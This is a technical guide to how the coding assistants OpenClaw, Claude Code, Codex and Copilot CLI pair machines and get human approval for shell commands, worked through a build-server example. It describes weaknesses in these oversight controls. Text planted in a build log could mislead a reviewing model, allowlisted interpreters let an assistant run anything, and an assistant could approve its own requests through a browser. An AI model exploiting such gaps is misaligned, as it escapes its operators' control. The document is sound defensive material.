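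When a node connects from a private address, the gateway tries to log in to that machine over SSH. It continues only if it already trusts the machine's SSH key. It then gets the identity of the OpenClaw program there and approves the node's request only if the device ID and public key match exactly. Being on the same office network or changing a laptop's name is not enough to pass this check.

The software always makes this comparison, which a careful administrator would otherwise make by hand. Fewer prompts also mean the remaining ones get more attention. Arguably, admitting the machine as a node adds no new access, since the gateway can already log in to it.

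The argument against the SSH check is that it can admit a machine nobody meant to admit, since a successful login proves only that the gateway has access. A company's gateway may hold an SSH key for forty servers because someone once needed it for backups. If a colleague starts the node program on one of them as an experiment, the gateway may admit it and approve its first command list without anyone's approval. By default, the node's own rules then allow every program to run without asking, so the assistant can run commands on that server because of a key meant for backups. The SSH check is a good default for one person's laptop and home server, but on a team's gateway an administrator should turn it off or limit it to addresses where she wants new nodes.

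**Trusted address range.** An administrator can list addresses whose devices need no manual admission, for example all 256 addresses beginning with 192.168.1. An address is weak evidence of who owns a machine, so OpenClaw still requires a person to approve the node's commands. Kasselman and colleagues likewise recommend combining any network restriction with other controls.

Admission by setup link is also partly automatic. If an administrator created the link, the gateway admits the machine and approves its first command list, including the ability to run programs, in one step. Creating the link counts as approving a list the administrator hasn't seen.

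OpenClaw is also testing a way to admit a machine that requires more from the owner. The machine redeems an invitation, and the owner compares a six-digit code and approves a signed description of the machine and its commands. The gateway then pairs the machine automatically, but only once and only for commands in that description. For a server, this is better than the ordinary setup link because the owner sees the list of commands before it takes effect. However, the machine still supplies the name and platform in the description.

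### Expiry and revocation

The ten-minute limit applies only to the setup link. Once ci-3 has its device token, it can reconnect next month, and canceling the link will not remove the machine. This is sensible because needing a new link every ten minutes would be impractical for a build server, but somebody has to remember to remove machines.

Security designers often give long-running programs a short-lived access token and a refresh token that obtains the next one. A thief who copies only the access token soon loses access, but Kasselman and colleagues warn that a thief with the refresh token can continue indefinitely. Like Silverlock, they suggest tying tokens to a separate key. OpenClaw does something similar by requiring a fresh signature for each connection, so a thief would need ci-3's private key as well as its token. If both are ordinary files under one account, a program that can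 read one can probably read the other. A key inside a security chip is harder to copy, though an intruder who controls the machine can still use it there.

An administrator removes a node by running a single command on the gateway. The gateway then withdraws the machine's node role, deletes its approved command list and disconnects it. The gateway can also replace a device token without removing the machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*, only operators with administrator rights can replace or revoke a node's token.

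Removal has some gaps:

- If the machine also has an operator role, it loses only the node role and can still control the gateway.
- Work that has already started may finish. The gateway does check again before it starts an agent request that came from the node and is still waiting in a queue.
- Removal cannot recover anything that has already left the machine. If the assistant has printed the deployment key, the team must replace that key.
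- The machine may come back. Removal deletes the record of a device that was only a node, so its next request may look like a first one. If the SSH check is on, the gateway could admit it again. The administrator should stop the node program on ci-3 as well.

### Pairing ci-3

The developer responsible for ci-3, who also administers the gateway, wants the assistant to look at the disk but not run programs. A setup link would be quick, but it would approve ci-3's whole first list without her seeing it, so she admits the machine manually.

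She first adds `system.run`, OpenClaw's command for running programs, to the gateway's list of forbidden node commands. She also turns off the SSH check. The gateway can log in to ci-3, so with the check on, it would approve everything before she read it. Then she starts the node program on ci-3 with the gateway's address, certificate fingerprint and shared password.

On the gateway she approves the device, waits for ci-3 to reconnect, and approves its commands:

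```
openclaw devices list
openclaw devices approve <device request>
openclaw nodes pending
openclaw nodes approve <node request>
openclaw nodes describe --node ci-3
```

The first two commands admit the machine. Before typing the second, she compares the machine's device ID with the one on ci-3. While ci-3 waits, it retries at least every 30 seconds, so she doesn't have to restart anything. The next two commands concern the machine's list. The last command shows what she has approved.

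She should also delete the shared password from ci-3 once the machine has its own device token and no longer needs it. OpenClaw gives full operator access to anyone who connects with that password, and ci-3 runs test code from outside contributors.

The result for three commands is as follows:

| Command on ci-3 | Offered by the node | In the approved list | Allowed by gateway policy | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
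| List a directory | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Run a program | yes | yes | no | no |
| A command added by a later update | yes | no | yes | no |

In the second row, the developer approved a list that includes running programs, and only the gateway's policy blocks that command. If a colleague later deletes the policy rule, the command will start working without a new approval. It would be safer to restrict program execution in ci-3's own rules as well, or to configure the node so that it never offers the command.

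This setup prevents the damage that an open SSH session would allow. The assistant can list directories, though this is less useful than a tool that adds up their sizes. Each listing also requires a session with administrator rights, because OpenClaw treats browsing another machine's files as sensitive. The assistant might report that the build cache holds thousands of old files and is the likely cause, but it can't delete them or restart the build service until somebody lets it run a command.

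## OpenClaw: approving a command

To let the assistant clean up ci-3, the developer has to lift the gateway's ban on `system.run`. If she changes nothing else, the assistant gets an unrestricted shell, because a newly set-up node allows every program without requiring approval. OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, which covers the tool the assistant uses to run shell commands, gives the same default for the gateway's own machine. She should change the rules on ci-3 before she lifts the ban.

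### Five modes

OpenClaw's rules are based on an allowlist, a list of commands that may run without approval. The mode determines what happens to all other commands.

| Mode | Command on the list | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| deny | refused | refused |
| allowlist | runs | refused without asking anyone |
| ask | runs | waits for a person |
| auto | runs | goes to a reviewing model, which can allow it, refuse it or ask a person |
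| full | runs | runs |

The gateway has one copy of this policy and each node has its own. When they differ, the stricter one applies, according to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*. If the gateway is set to full and ci-3 to ask, the assistant has to ask. The documented exception is for commands on the gateway's own machine, where an administrator can give a single conversation full access that overrides the machine's stricter rules, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*.

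In auto mode, OpenClaw makes a second call to a language model to review each unlisted command, and includes an excerpt of the conversation. This reviewer can allow a command of low or medium risk to run once. If it refuses, the assistant gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, a person decides. On a node, the reviewer handles only simple commands that give the program's full path and fixed arguments, and a person decides on the rest.

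Unless the administrator picks another model, the reviewer is the same model that proposed the command. The excerpt it reads also includes the output of earlier commands, so malicious text in a build log that misled the assistant may mislead the reviewer too. OpenClaw labels each part of the excerpt by origin and tells the reviewer to treat it as evidence, which should help. OpenClaw also sends back any command containing text addressed to the reviewer. Still, auto mode relies on a model's judgment to catch the assistant's mistakes, so it is weaker than a rule that requires no judgment.

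### Is "full" a reasonable default?

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls the default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It assumes that one trusted person controls the gateway and its nodes. Sessions that run OpenAI's Codex inside OpenClaw have a similar default. OpenClaw explains that without it, unattended work would stop at prompts that nobody is around to answer.

Waiting for approval is a real problem when nobody is around to give it. An assistant that needs permission at three in the morning will wait until someone wakes up. Full mode is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who runs OpenClaw on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, just as it is on a disposable virtual machine.

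But the sandbox is also off by default, so on a fresh installation, only the rights of the account running a command limit what it can do. The same page on the trust model advises people to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance, but the default settings don't follow this advice. OpenClaw has an auto mode between full access and constant interruptions, and recommends it for coding assistants. Making auto the default would have kept most of the convenience.

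The setup link makes this worse for servers because it approves the ability to run programs while leaving the machine's own rules set to "full". OpenClaw advises configuring those rules before using the link, but an administrator who hasn't read that advice gets no prompt to do so.

### Rules for ci-3

The developer wants the assistant to measure directories freely and to ask about everything else. She runs these commands on the gateway:

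```
openclaw approvals set --node ci-3 --stdin <<'EOF'
{
  version: 1,
  defaults: { security: "allowlist", ask: "on-miss", askFallback: "deny" },
  agents: { main: { allowlist: [
    { pattern: "/usr/bin/du", argPattern: "^-xhd1 /srv/build$" }
  ] } }
}
EOF
openclaw config set tools.exec.mode ask
openclaw gateway restart
openclaw approvals get --node ci-3
```

The first command replaces the policy on ci-3. "Allowlist" and "on-miss" together set ask mode, and "main" names the assistant the list applies to. The next two commands set the gateway's own copy of the policy to ask mode. The last prints both policies and their combined result, which is worth checking before she lifts the ban on `system.run`.

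The single entry permits `du`, a program that adds up the sizes of directories. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an entry with a full path, such as `/usr/bin/du`, matches only the program at that path. An entry with a bare name, such as `du`, matches whatever program the system finds under that name in its usual directories, but not a file called `du` that someone runs from the current folder.

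The second part of the entry is a regular expression (a text pattern) that OpenClaw compares with the command's arguments. The marks `^` and `$` require the pattern to match the arguments from beginning to end. Without the `$`, the assistant could add further directories after `/srv/build` and the command would still match. A broader entry for the same program also removes the restriction. For example, a second entry for `/usr/bin/du` with no argument pattern allows every use of `du`.

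When commands are joined together, OpenClaw checks each part and runs the chain without asking only if every part is permitted. This prevents the assistant from adding an unapproved deletion to a harmless measurement. OpenClaw also won't run commands without asking if they write their output to a file or insert another command's output into their own text. An administrator can let a few simple text filters, such as `head` and `wc`, run without entries of their own, but only on text they receive from another command. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* excludes `awk`, `sed` and `jq` from this exception because OpenClaw can't verify that they will process only that text.

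### When a permitted program can run anything

Suppose the developer gets tired of approving Python scripts and adds `python3` to the list. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions a script contains, and the list checks only the interpreter's name, not the script's contents. The assistant can then delete the release archive or read the deployment key without asking anyone, because a Python script can do anything the "build" account can.

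The same is true of other interpreters and of build tools, which are meant to run a project's code. Some utilities with harmless-sounding names can also start other programs. A list of permitted programs is better than the list of forbidden commands that Bouras and colleagues tested, because forgetting to list a program leads to an approval request rather than a harmful command running without approval. But a single general-purpose program on the list makes the rest of it irrelevant.

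An argument pattern that permits only `python3 cleanup.py` is effective only if the assistant can't change cleanup.py. Otherwise, the assistant can put any code in the file and run it with the permitted command. OpenClaw has a setting that requires approval when the command itself contains code, but it is off by default, recognizes only known forms, and doesn't inspect code in files.

Removing the assistant's file-editing tools also does little to stop it from changing files. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* points out that tool rules match tools by name, so an assistant without the "write" tool can still write files through the shell. Only the sandbox or the account's permissions can make the shell read-only.

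### One command, from request to execution

The assistant has now measured the directories and found that the build cache fills most of the disk. The project's folder on ci-3 contains cleanup.py, a script that deletes cached files older than two weeks, and the assistant wants to run it. Python isn't on the list, so this happens:

1. The assistant calls the exec tool with the command `python3 cleanup.py`, the directory `/srv/build` and the node ci-3.
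2. OpenClaw prepares a plan that fixes the command, the directory and the session, meaning the conversation the request came from. For a script like this one, the plan also includes a snapshot of the file.
3. The gateway stores the plan and sends an approval request to the devices of people who may answer it.
4. The developer sees the request on her phone. She can allow the command once or refuse it, and where the policy permits she can also choose "Always allow here".
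5. If she allows it, the gateway sends the stored plan to ci-3. It ignores any change that the calling program has since made to the command, directory or session, and rejects the request if its environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) have changed.
6. The program on ci-3 checks its own policy again, compares the files with the plan and starts the command.
7. The output goes back to the assistant, which has been waiting in the same tool call.

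Step 5 prevents a faulty or malicious program from showing the developer one command and running another, which would be possible if the gateway asked the caller for the command again after the approval. The check at step 6 ensures that if an administrator tightened the rules on ci-3 while the request was waiting, the new rules apply even though the developer has approved the command.

If ci-3 goes offline, OpenClaw refuses the command and doesn't send it to another node. If the developer cancels the conversation while the request is waiting, approving it later has no effect.

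### Who can say yes

The right to approve requests is separate from the ordinary right to give the assistant work. OpenClaw advises administrators to treat the approval right as equivalent to remote control of the machine, and they should, because a person who can approve any command can in effect run one.

Requests can appear on the gateway's web page, in OpenClaw's Mac and phone apps, or in a chat service such as Slack. In a chat, the approver replies with `/approve`, the request number and a decision. By default, a request can also be approved from the Slack or Microsoft Teams conversation it came from, so a colleague who asks for something in a team channel may be able to approve it. Discord and Telegram use a list of approvers. For a server like ci-3, an administrator would do better to send requests to named people.

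After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked for a confirmation that the assistant could not complete by itself. OpenClaw partly provides this. The exec tool blocks `/approve`, so the assistant can't approve its own request from the shell. On a Mac, the app hides its approval panels from the assistant's screenshots and blocks the assistant's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is open, so an assistant with control of the screen can't click the button itself. This does not cover an assistant that controls a web browser, because the browser could be signed in to the page where approvals appear. OpenClaw warns users against combining approvals with unrestricted computer control for a model they don't trust.

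### When nobody can be reached

By default, a request that isn't answered within 30 minutes counts as refused. If no connected device can show the request, OpenClaw applies a fallback setting, which the rules for ci-3 set to "deny". The fallback is also "deny" if an administrator leaves the setting out.

The alternatives are "allowlist", which runs the command only if the list permits it, and "full", which adds no restriction beyond the policy already in force. Under ask mode, unlisted commands still don't run when the fallback is "full". However, "full" is dangerous with an older pair of settings that allows every program but asks each time. An administrator who chooses that pair probably wants to see every command, but most would run without her seeing them whenever her devices were offline.

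Refusing the command leaves the disk on ci-3 full until somebody picks up a phone. That is inconvenient, but the team can then fix it in a minute, whereas a deleted archive may be gone for good.

### What the approval covers

Approval binding means tying an approval to the exact command, machine, directory and files that the approver saw. Without it, an approval is only a yes to some text, and the same text can do different things depending on where it runs and which files it finds there. OpenClaw binds the following:

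| Part of the request | What OpenClaw requires when the command runs |
|---|---|
| Arguments | exactly the approved ones |
| Directory | the approved one |
| Environment | no changes to the variables set for this command |
| Machine | the node named in the request |
| Program | the same file at the same location, with unchanged contents if the file is writable |
| Script | unchanged contents, if OpenClaw can identify a single script file |

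The machine is on this list because an approval meant for one machine could originally be used on another as well. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory from March of that year, this was possible because approvals did not name their node.

The check on the program guards against substitution. When a command gives only a name such as `python3`, Linux searches a series of directories, called the PATH, and runs the first match. Anyone who can put a file named `python3` in an earlier directory can have it run instead of the real one. OpenClaw looks up the program's real location and refuses the command if a later lookup finds a different location. For a program that could have been modified in place, it also compares a fingerprint of the contents.

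If an approved command on a node starts a shell that starts other programs, the plan doesn't record the identity of each of those programs. The node begins checking them only when the approved request arrives, so it wouldn't detect if someone replaced one of them while the request was waiting for an answer.

#### cleanup.py changes

The developer opens cleanup.py, sees that it deletes only old cache files, and allows the command once. Just before ci-3 runs the command, a colleague's update changes cleanup.py in the project folder. The new version also deletes releases more than a year old, because the colleague mistakenly believes there is a second copy of the archive.

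The command is still `python3 cleanup.py`, in the same directory, with the same Python. A system that compared only the command's text would run it, and so would a person who typed it into an open SSH session without rereading the file. OpenClaw compares the script with its snapshot, finds a difference and blocks the command. The assistant can make a new request, in which case OpenClaw takes a new snapshot and the developer has another chance to read the script.

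The Mac app's approval panel shows the command, the directory and the program's location, so the user must open the script separately and read it to know what it does. Binding ensures that the file has not changed between the assistant's request and the run. Experiments would be needed to show whether people look before they tap "allow".

#### What binding can miss

OpenClaw describes its file binding as "best-effort". It covers one script file, but most programs depend on more than one file. If a second file lists the directories that cleanup.py should empty, somebody can add the release archive to that list after the approval, and the check will still pass. Any other code that the script loads can also be changed after the approval without failing the check.

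Sometimes OpenClaw can't tell which file a command will run. Many JavaScript projects, for instance, store their test command under a short name in a configuration file, and running that name can start almost anything. OpenClaw refuses to run such a command even with the developer's approval. It suggests using a sandbox, using a separate machine, or explicitly trusting the command through the list or full mode.

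This is better than a prompt that implies more checking than OpenClaw can do. But a build server mostly runs ordinary test commands, and an administrator who can't approve them may well switch ci-3 to full and leave it there. Running the tests in a sandbox and using ask mode for everything else would be better, though it takes more work to set up.

### "Always allow here"

Choosing "Always allow here" adds an entry to that assistant's list, tied to the exact arguments and the directory. The directory matters because many commands use relative paths, so `rm -r old` removes one folder when run in the build cache and a different one in the release archive. Entries saved before version 2026.8.1 were not tied to a directory. OpenClaw has since deactivated them, so users must approve those commands again.

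"Allow once" is the safer choice for cleanup.py. Permanent approval saves an entry with the command's arguments and directory, but OpenClaw does not list the script's contents as part of what the entry covers. Permanently approving `python3 cleanup.py` would therefore seem to approve later versions of the file too.

When Codex runs on the gateway, OpenClaw can also save a permanent approval for a tool on an MCP server, which covers the tool with any arguments. This is harmless for a tool that reports free disk space, but for a tool that runs whatever command it receives, it has the same effect as full mode. Removing the approval takes effect only when OpenClaw next prepares a session, so the administrator should start a new session or restart the current one.

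### Standing grants for scheduled jobs

OpenClaw can run an assistant on a schedule, for example every night at 2 a.m. An approval prompt is useless at that hour because no one is likely to answer it, and a permanent entry in the list would also apply to the assistant's other work. OpenClaw therefore has standing grants, which are stored approvals that let the same operation run again without another prompt.

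When a scheduled job on the gateway's machine needs approval to run a command and the approver chooses "Always allow", the gateway creates a grant for that assistant, that job with its current configuration, and that exact command, directory and environment. A difference of even one byte makes the approval prompt appear again. The approval request describes what the grant will cover.

Standing grants work only for commands on the gateway's own machine. A scheduled job that runs commands on a node such as ci-3 can't prompt anyone for approval, so the node's rules must already permit the command. If the team only wants to run the same cleanup every night, an ordinary Linux scheduled task would do it without an assistant.

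A grant stops working in any of these cases:

- Somebody deletes the job or changes it in substance. Changing it back doesn't restore the grant, but pausing and resuming an unchanged job preserves it.
- Somebody revokes the grant, or it expires.
- The record of the original approval no longer exists.

OpenClaw requires approval every time a command runs a file that could change or includes code that needs explicit review, so a standing grant doesn't cover these commands. For example, a nightly `python3 cleanup.py` would need approval every night unless the script were protected against changes. This rule makes standing grants less convenient but much safer, because a changed script could otherwise go unnoticed under a grant that nobody has reviewed for a year.

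By default, a grant lasts until somebody revokes it. An administrator can set a lifetime in days for all new grants, or for a single one when she approves it. The commands, as OpenClaw's *Approvals* gives them, are:

```
openclaw approvals pending
openclaw approvals resolve <id> allow-always --expires-in-days 30
openclaw approvals grants list
openclaw approvals grants revoke <grant-id>
```

The third command lists each grant with its job, its exact command, how often the job has used it and when it expires. The web page shows the same list with a button to revoke each grant. Revoking a grant doesn't stop a command that has already started.

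A default lifetime of, say, 90 days for approvals would be wiser than none, because the machine can change even if the command doesn't. Approval to empty a folder is harmless until someone starts keeping something important there, and renewing it gives the approver a chance to notice the change.

### Where approvals stop

An approval determines whether a command starts but doesn't limit what the command can do afterwards. Once the developer allows cleanup.py, the script runs with all the rights of the "build" account, including the right to read the deployment key.

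Those rights may include changing the node's policy, which OpenClaw keeps in a database, by default in the home directory of the account that runs the node program. If that account is "build", an approved script could change the policy, and so could the outside contributors' tests that run on ci-3 every day. Running the node program under a separate account would prevent the tests from changing the policy, but the assistant's approved commands would also run under that account and could still change it. If that matters, the team needs a sandbox or another machine.

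Approvals also don't protect the users of one gateway from one another. OpenClaw describes them as guardrails for the person in charge, and everyone who can message an assistant shares its authority to use tools. If two colleagues can write to the assistant, it will make requests on ci-3 for either of them, and a command that one has permanently allowed will run for the other without a prompt. That suits a team whose members trust each other. For people who don't, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways, preferably under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

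## Claude Code and Codex: steering a machine from a phone

OpenClaw's users run the gateway themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI supply the connection between phone and machine as part of their coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, so a developer needs little more than an account and a phone app. She can start a session on ci-3, leave the office and approve the assistant's commands from the train.

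### How Claude Code connects

Claude Code usually takes its instructions from someone typing in a terminal. A feature called Remote Control makes the same session available in the Claude phone app and on the claude.ai website. Anthropic describes the connection roughly as follows:

1. The developer signs in to her Claude account on the machine and starts Remote Control there.
2. The program on the machine contacts Anthropic's servers over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. It registers the session and then polls, meaning that it keeps asking whether there is any work.
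3. She opens the session on her phone, either from a list or by scanning a QR code in the terminal.
4. Her message goes to Anthropic's servers, which pass it to the program on the machine.
5. The program carries out the model's tool requests locally and sends the conversation back through the same servers.

The machine makes only outgoing connections and never opens a port, a numbered entry point where a program waits for others to connect. Anthropic's servers relay messages between the phone and the machine and check who is signed in.

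The QR code is only a shortcut to the session's web address. It doesn't pair the phone with the machine, since by default any device signed in to the same account can find the session in the list. Signing in therefore serves the same purpose as pairing in OpenClaw.

The connection uses several short-lived credentials, each with its own purpose and expiry, so a thief who copied one could do little with it. The login that produces them would be more useful to a thief. Remote Control doesn't accept API keys or the long-lived tokens that can only send requests to the model, so the developer has to leave a full login on ci-3, where outside contributors' tests run every day. She should run Claude Code under a separate Linux account, because a test running as "build" may be able to read any login stored by "build".

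### What stays on the machine

Commands run on the developer's machine, and her files stay there. But while Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the session's transcript, which includes her messages, the model's replies and the tool activity. Anthropic uses it to keep her devices in sync and to restore the session after a network failure. Organizations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data can't turn on Remote Control.

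The contents of your files can therefore leave your machine even though the files themselves stay there. If the assistant prints the deployment key while inspecting ci-3, the key becomes part of the tool activity, and anyone who can open the session may be able to read it without sending a command.

Anthropic also restricts who can turn the feature on. In company accounts, it is off until an owner enables it. A settings file stored with a project's code can turn automatic connection off but not on, so an outside contributor can't use it to connect the machines of everyone who opens the project.

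### Trusted Devices

Anthropic offers a stricter check called Trusted Devices, which is in beta and off by default. Once it is on, a phone, browser or desktop app must meet two conditions before it can view or steer a new session.

The device must be enrolled. Claude offers enrollment only shortly after a full sign-in, which includes the company's login system if there is one. The device then gets its own credential, and Anthropic stores the device's public key, name, platform and enrollment date.

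The user's sign-in must also be no more than 18 hours old. After that, she confirms her presence with her face, her fingerprint or a passkey (a login key kept on a device). The check happens on the device, so Anthropic never receives the fingerprint or face data. Someone without any of these can use a hardware security key or sign in again.

Suppose the developer passes this check at 8 a.m. and a thief steals her unlocked phone at noon. He can steer her sessions without another check until 2 a.m., unless she acts first. She can remove the phone in her account settings, which revokes its credential immediately. If she can't sign in, an administrator can sign her out everywhere and revoke all her enrolled devices. Neither step undoes commands that have already run, so she should also stop the session on ci-3 and review what it did.

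The setting applies only to sessions that start after someone turns it on. Sessions already running continue without the device check until they end, which can take weeks on a build server. This is a serious gap because an administrator is quite likely to turn the setting on when she suspects that someone has stolen an account, and the sessions she is worried about are then unprotected. She needs to end the existing sessions and start new ones.

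Most people need to glance at a phone only once a day. That is little effort for something that can run commands on a server, and Anthropic would do better to make it the default.

### Codex and its relay

OpenAI announced phone access to Codex on May 14, 2026, in *Work with Codex from anywhere*. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's. Files, credentials and permissions stay on the computer where Codex runs, and a relay makes it reachable without exposing it to the public internet. From the phone, the user can start work, read terminal output, approve commands and change the model.

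To connect a phone, the user scans a QR code on the host's screen. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, both devices must use the same ChatGPT account and workspace (an organization's shared area), and the user must complete any two-factor or passkey check the account requires. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* says users now get the code through "Control this Mac or PC" in the connection settings of the ChatGPT desktop app, which replaced the separate Codex app in July.

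On June 25, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced one-to-one pairing between each phone and each host, so a phone paired with the developer's office Mac now has no access to her home computer until she scans a QR code there too. Links that nobody had used since June 8 had to be paired again. Signing out turns remote control off but keeps the pairings, so if she loses her phone, she has to remove it in the host's connection settings.

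OpenAI calls the relay "secure" but doesn't explain in these pages how it encrypts messages. Vaughan (2026), an independent blogger, writes that since June 18 Codex's remote programs have communicated through it over channels built with Noise, a framework for designing encrypted connections. If that encryption runs all the way from phone to host, the relay can't read or alter an approval. But OpenAI says the relay syncs the session's state and context wherever the user is signed in, so OpenAI may still hold some readable data.

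### From the Mac to ci-3

OpenAI's instructions explain how to connect a phone to a Mac or Windows computer, but ci-3 runs Linux. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.21* (2026) lists a test version of Codex's command-line program that prints a short-lived pairing code, which would suit a server without a screen. In the documented route, the phone connects to a Mac, which connects to ci-3 over SSH.

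Codex reads the names of servers from the developer's SSH configuration file and connects with the keys she already has. An entry for ci-3 might look like this:

```
Host ci-3
  HostName ci-3.example.com
  User build
  IdentityFile ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

She then installs Codex on ci-3, signs in there, and selects the server and a folder in the desktop app. The phone never needs or receives the SSH key, because the Mac uses it to connect to the server.

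The third line largely determines what the assistant can do. Logged in as "build", it can delete the release archive and read the deployment key, unless Codex's own settings on ci-3 prevent it. The developer could create a "cleanup" account that can change files only in the build cache and can't read the deployment key, and put that name on the third line. OpenAI recommends least-privilege accounts for these connections, but an existing login key usually gives access to an existing account, which probably has more rights than this job requires.

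OpenAI has also released a plugin that lets Codex rent a server from the hosting company DigitalOcean, set up SSH access and attach it as a workspace, which is convenient for users who want a disposable machine.

### Copilot CLI

GitHub's coding assistant for the terminal, Copilot CLI, has a similar feature. The program on the machine polls GitHub for instructions and sends it the conversation, tool activity and permission requests. Only the account that started the session can control it. The terminal and the phone both remain active, and Copilot uses the first answer it receives to a permission request. Company owners can block remote control of sessions on particular machines, or require the controlling device to have signed in through the company's login system. Slash commands, including `/allow-all`, don't work remotely, so someone holding the phone can't use that command to turn off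 permission requests but can still approve each one.

### The phone gets the session's authority

All three products give the phone nearly the same power as the keyboard. If a session on a build server can delete the release archive, a person with the phone can delete it too. None of the products uses the relay to restrict which commands can run, so the connection adds no set to the intersection in the earlier formula for effective authority.

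The restrictions are set on the host. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes two main controls: the approval mode, which determines when Codex asks before running a command, and the sandbox mode, which determines which files it can read or change. OpenAI confirms that both still apply when the user connects from a phone. If the developer has turned off approvals and the sandbox, connecting her phone doesn't turn them back on, so she will see output but no approval requests.

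Claude Code makes a few commands available only in the terminal. A line that starts with an exclamation mark goes directly to the shell when typed in the terminal, but reaches the model as an ordinary message when sent from a phone. This restriction does little to limit what someone can run from a phone, because they can ask the model to run the command and then approve it.

On ci-3, the developer can't use a command-line option to apply stricter settings when she starts Claude Code's remote server, because the server doesn't pass such options to its sessions. If she tries, Claude Code names the option and refuses to start, rather than running without the restriction. She has to put the sandbox in a settings file instead. She should also choose the project folder carefully, because the sandbox allows changes inside it. If the release archive is in `/srv/build`, a session started there can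 delete it, so she should start the session in `/srv/build/cache` instead.

### Do closed ports make it safe?

Attackers constantly scan the internet for machines that accept connections, and the program accepting them may have a flaw or lack a password. For this reason, OpenAI warns users not to expose Codex's own server program to a public network. A machine that only makes outgoing connections avoids this risk because it has no open ports for a scanner to find.

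But the outgoing connection also carries instructions back in, and the relay forwards them from anyone it accepts as the account's owner. A thief who signs in to the developer's Claude account from his own laptop can open the ci-3 session, read its history and ask for the deployment key. If Claude Code requires permission, the request appears on his screen, and he can grant it. All of this passes through the firewall as ordinary encrypted traffic to Anthropic, over a connection that ci-3 started.

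The approval fails here because one login can both give instructions and approve the resulting commands. OpenClaw lets a team assign those rights to different people, though a single owner often holds both.

Trusted Devices helps with some kinds of theft:

| What the attacker has | Closed ports | Trusted Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine's network address | stop him | not needed |
| A copied browser login | no effect | usually stops him |
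| The password and the second factor | no effect | he can enroll his own device |
| An enrolled phone, unlocked | no effect | he has up to 18 hours |

In the second row, the copied login lacks the enrolled browser's credential. The thief could perhaps enroll his own device if he copied the login just after a full sign-in. In the third row, he can complete the full sign-in that enrollment requires himself. A passkey or hardware key makes this harder, because he can't trick the developer into reading it out over the phone.

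Codex's one-to-one pairing gives better protection by default, at least against a thief with his own phone, because he needs the QR code from the host's screen as well as the account. He might still persuade the developer to send him a picture of the code, as in the IETF's examples of fraudulent pairing. The release note also mentions only mobile devices. OpenAI's earlier instructions let a signed-in Mac add another host through its settings and didn't mention a code, so a careful owner should check the list of connected devices on each host.

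A developer who approves commands from her phone also has to trust the company that runs the relay to deliver her answers faithfully, which she wouldn't have to do if she typed "yes" at her own keyboard. This adds less risk than it might seem to, since Anthropic and OpenAI already run the models that propose the commands.

If someone steals an account, the host's restrictions still work as long as the thief can't change them remotely. An assistant running as "cleanup" can't read the deployment key, no matter who makes or approves the request. On ci-3, the choice of Linux account therefore matters more than the closed ports.

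### The ci-3 request on a small screen

The assistant has found that the build cache is full and wants to delete old files. The developer has turned on notifications for permission requests, and her phone buzzes. In substance, the request might be:

```
Run this command?
python3 cleanup.py
```

She can't make a meaningful decision from this because it doesn't identify the machine or the files that will disappear. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) warned that people who approve an assistant's work on a small screen while doing something else may make more mistakes. Collins, in *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone*, used his phone to send a redesigned web page to GitHub, but wrote that a real project deserves more than a cursory look on a phone.

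The request would be much more useful in this form:

```
Machine:  ci-3 (live build server)
Account:  cleanup
Folder:   /srv/build/cache
Command:  find /srv/build/cache -type f -mtime +14 -delete
Effect:   deletes files not modified for over two weeks
Undo:     none; the next build recreates them
Asked:    14:05, 2 minutes ago
Approval: this command, once
```

The machine's name has to come from the host or the relay, not from the conversation. Claude Code first gives an unnamed session a title that includes the computer's name, then changes the title to reflect the user's first request. Two sessions called "Free disk space", one on a test server and one on ci-3, are easy to confuse. The developer can prevent this by naming the session `ci-3` when she starts it.

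The command matters even more. Unlike `python3 cleanup.py`, the `find` command shows where it will delete and which files it will choose. If the assistant still proposes the script, the phone should let her open the exact version that will run. The "Effect" line helps only if ordinary software works it out from the command. If the model writes it, an instruction planted in a build log could lead the model to write a reassuring description of a harmful command.

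The request includes the time because it may be out of date when the developer reads it. Claude Code keeps a permission request open until someone answers it, whereas OpenClaw refuses it after 30 minutes without an answer. A phone's focus mode can also delay the notification. If the developer finds the request at nine in the evening, a colleague may have emptied the cache or put something in it that the team needs.

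She should refuse a command when the phone screen doesn't show enough for her to judge it. The assistant can then propose a clearer command, or she can read the script when she is back at a computer.

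## Named actions and capability checks in place of a shell

A command like `python3 cleanup.py` is hard to judge because a shell runs whatever text it receives. A named action replaces the free command line with an operation that has a fixed name and checked arguments. For an action such as "delete cached files older than 14 days", the assistant chooses the number of days, and a program the team wrote and reviewed beforehand deletes the files.

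Two commercial products, from Remote.It and Binary Elements, work partly this way. Their makers' documentation describes how they should behave, but confirming that they do would require independent testing.

### Remote.It: grants on a consent screen

Remote.It lets people reach their devices over the internet, and its MCP server offers the same to an assistant. As Remote.It's *Permissions & Safety* explains, the user signs in through her own browser, and a consent screen lists the capabilities the assistant wants. The assistant gets an access token limited to the ones she grants, and never sees her password. These matter most for a server:

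| Capability | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| `device:read` | view devices and their services |
| `device:connect` | open and close connections to services |
| `device:write` | change devices, services and sharing |
| `device:execute` | use the scripting tools |
| `log:read` | read who connected, and when |

The user also chooses which organizations the grant covers. One option includes every organization she joins later, which is a broad permission to give in advance. The server refuses any call that falls outside either the grant or the account's existing rights, so an assistant signed in to a view-only account can only view, whatever she granted.

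These capabilities are broader than one like "delete files in the build cache on ci-3". `device:connect` specifies a type of action but no machine, so it covers every device the account can connect to in the chosen organizations. A developer who wants to expose only ci-3 could share just that device with a second account and sign the assistant in with that account.

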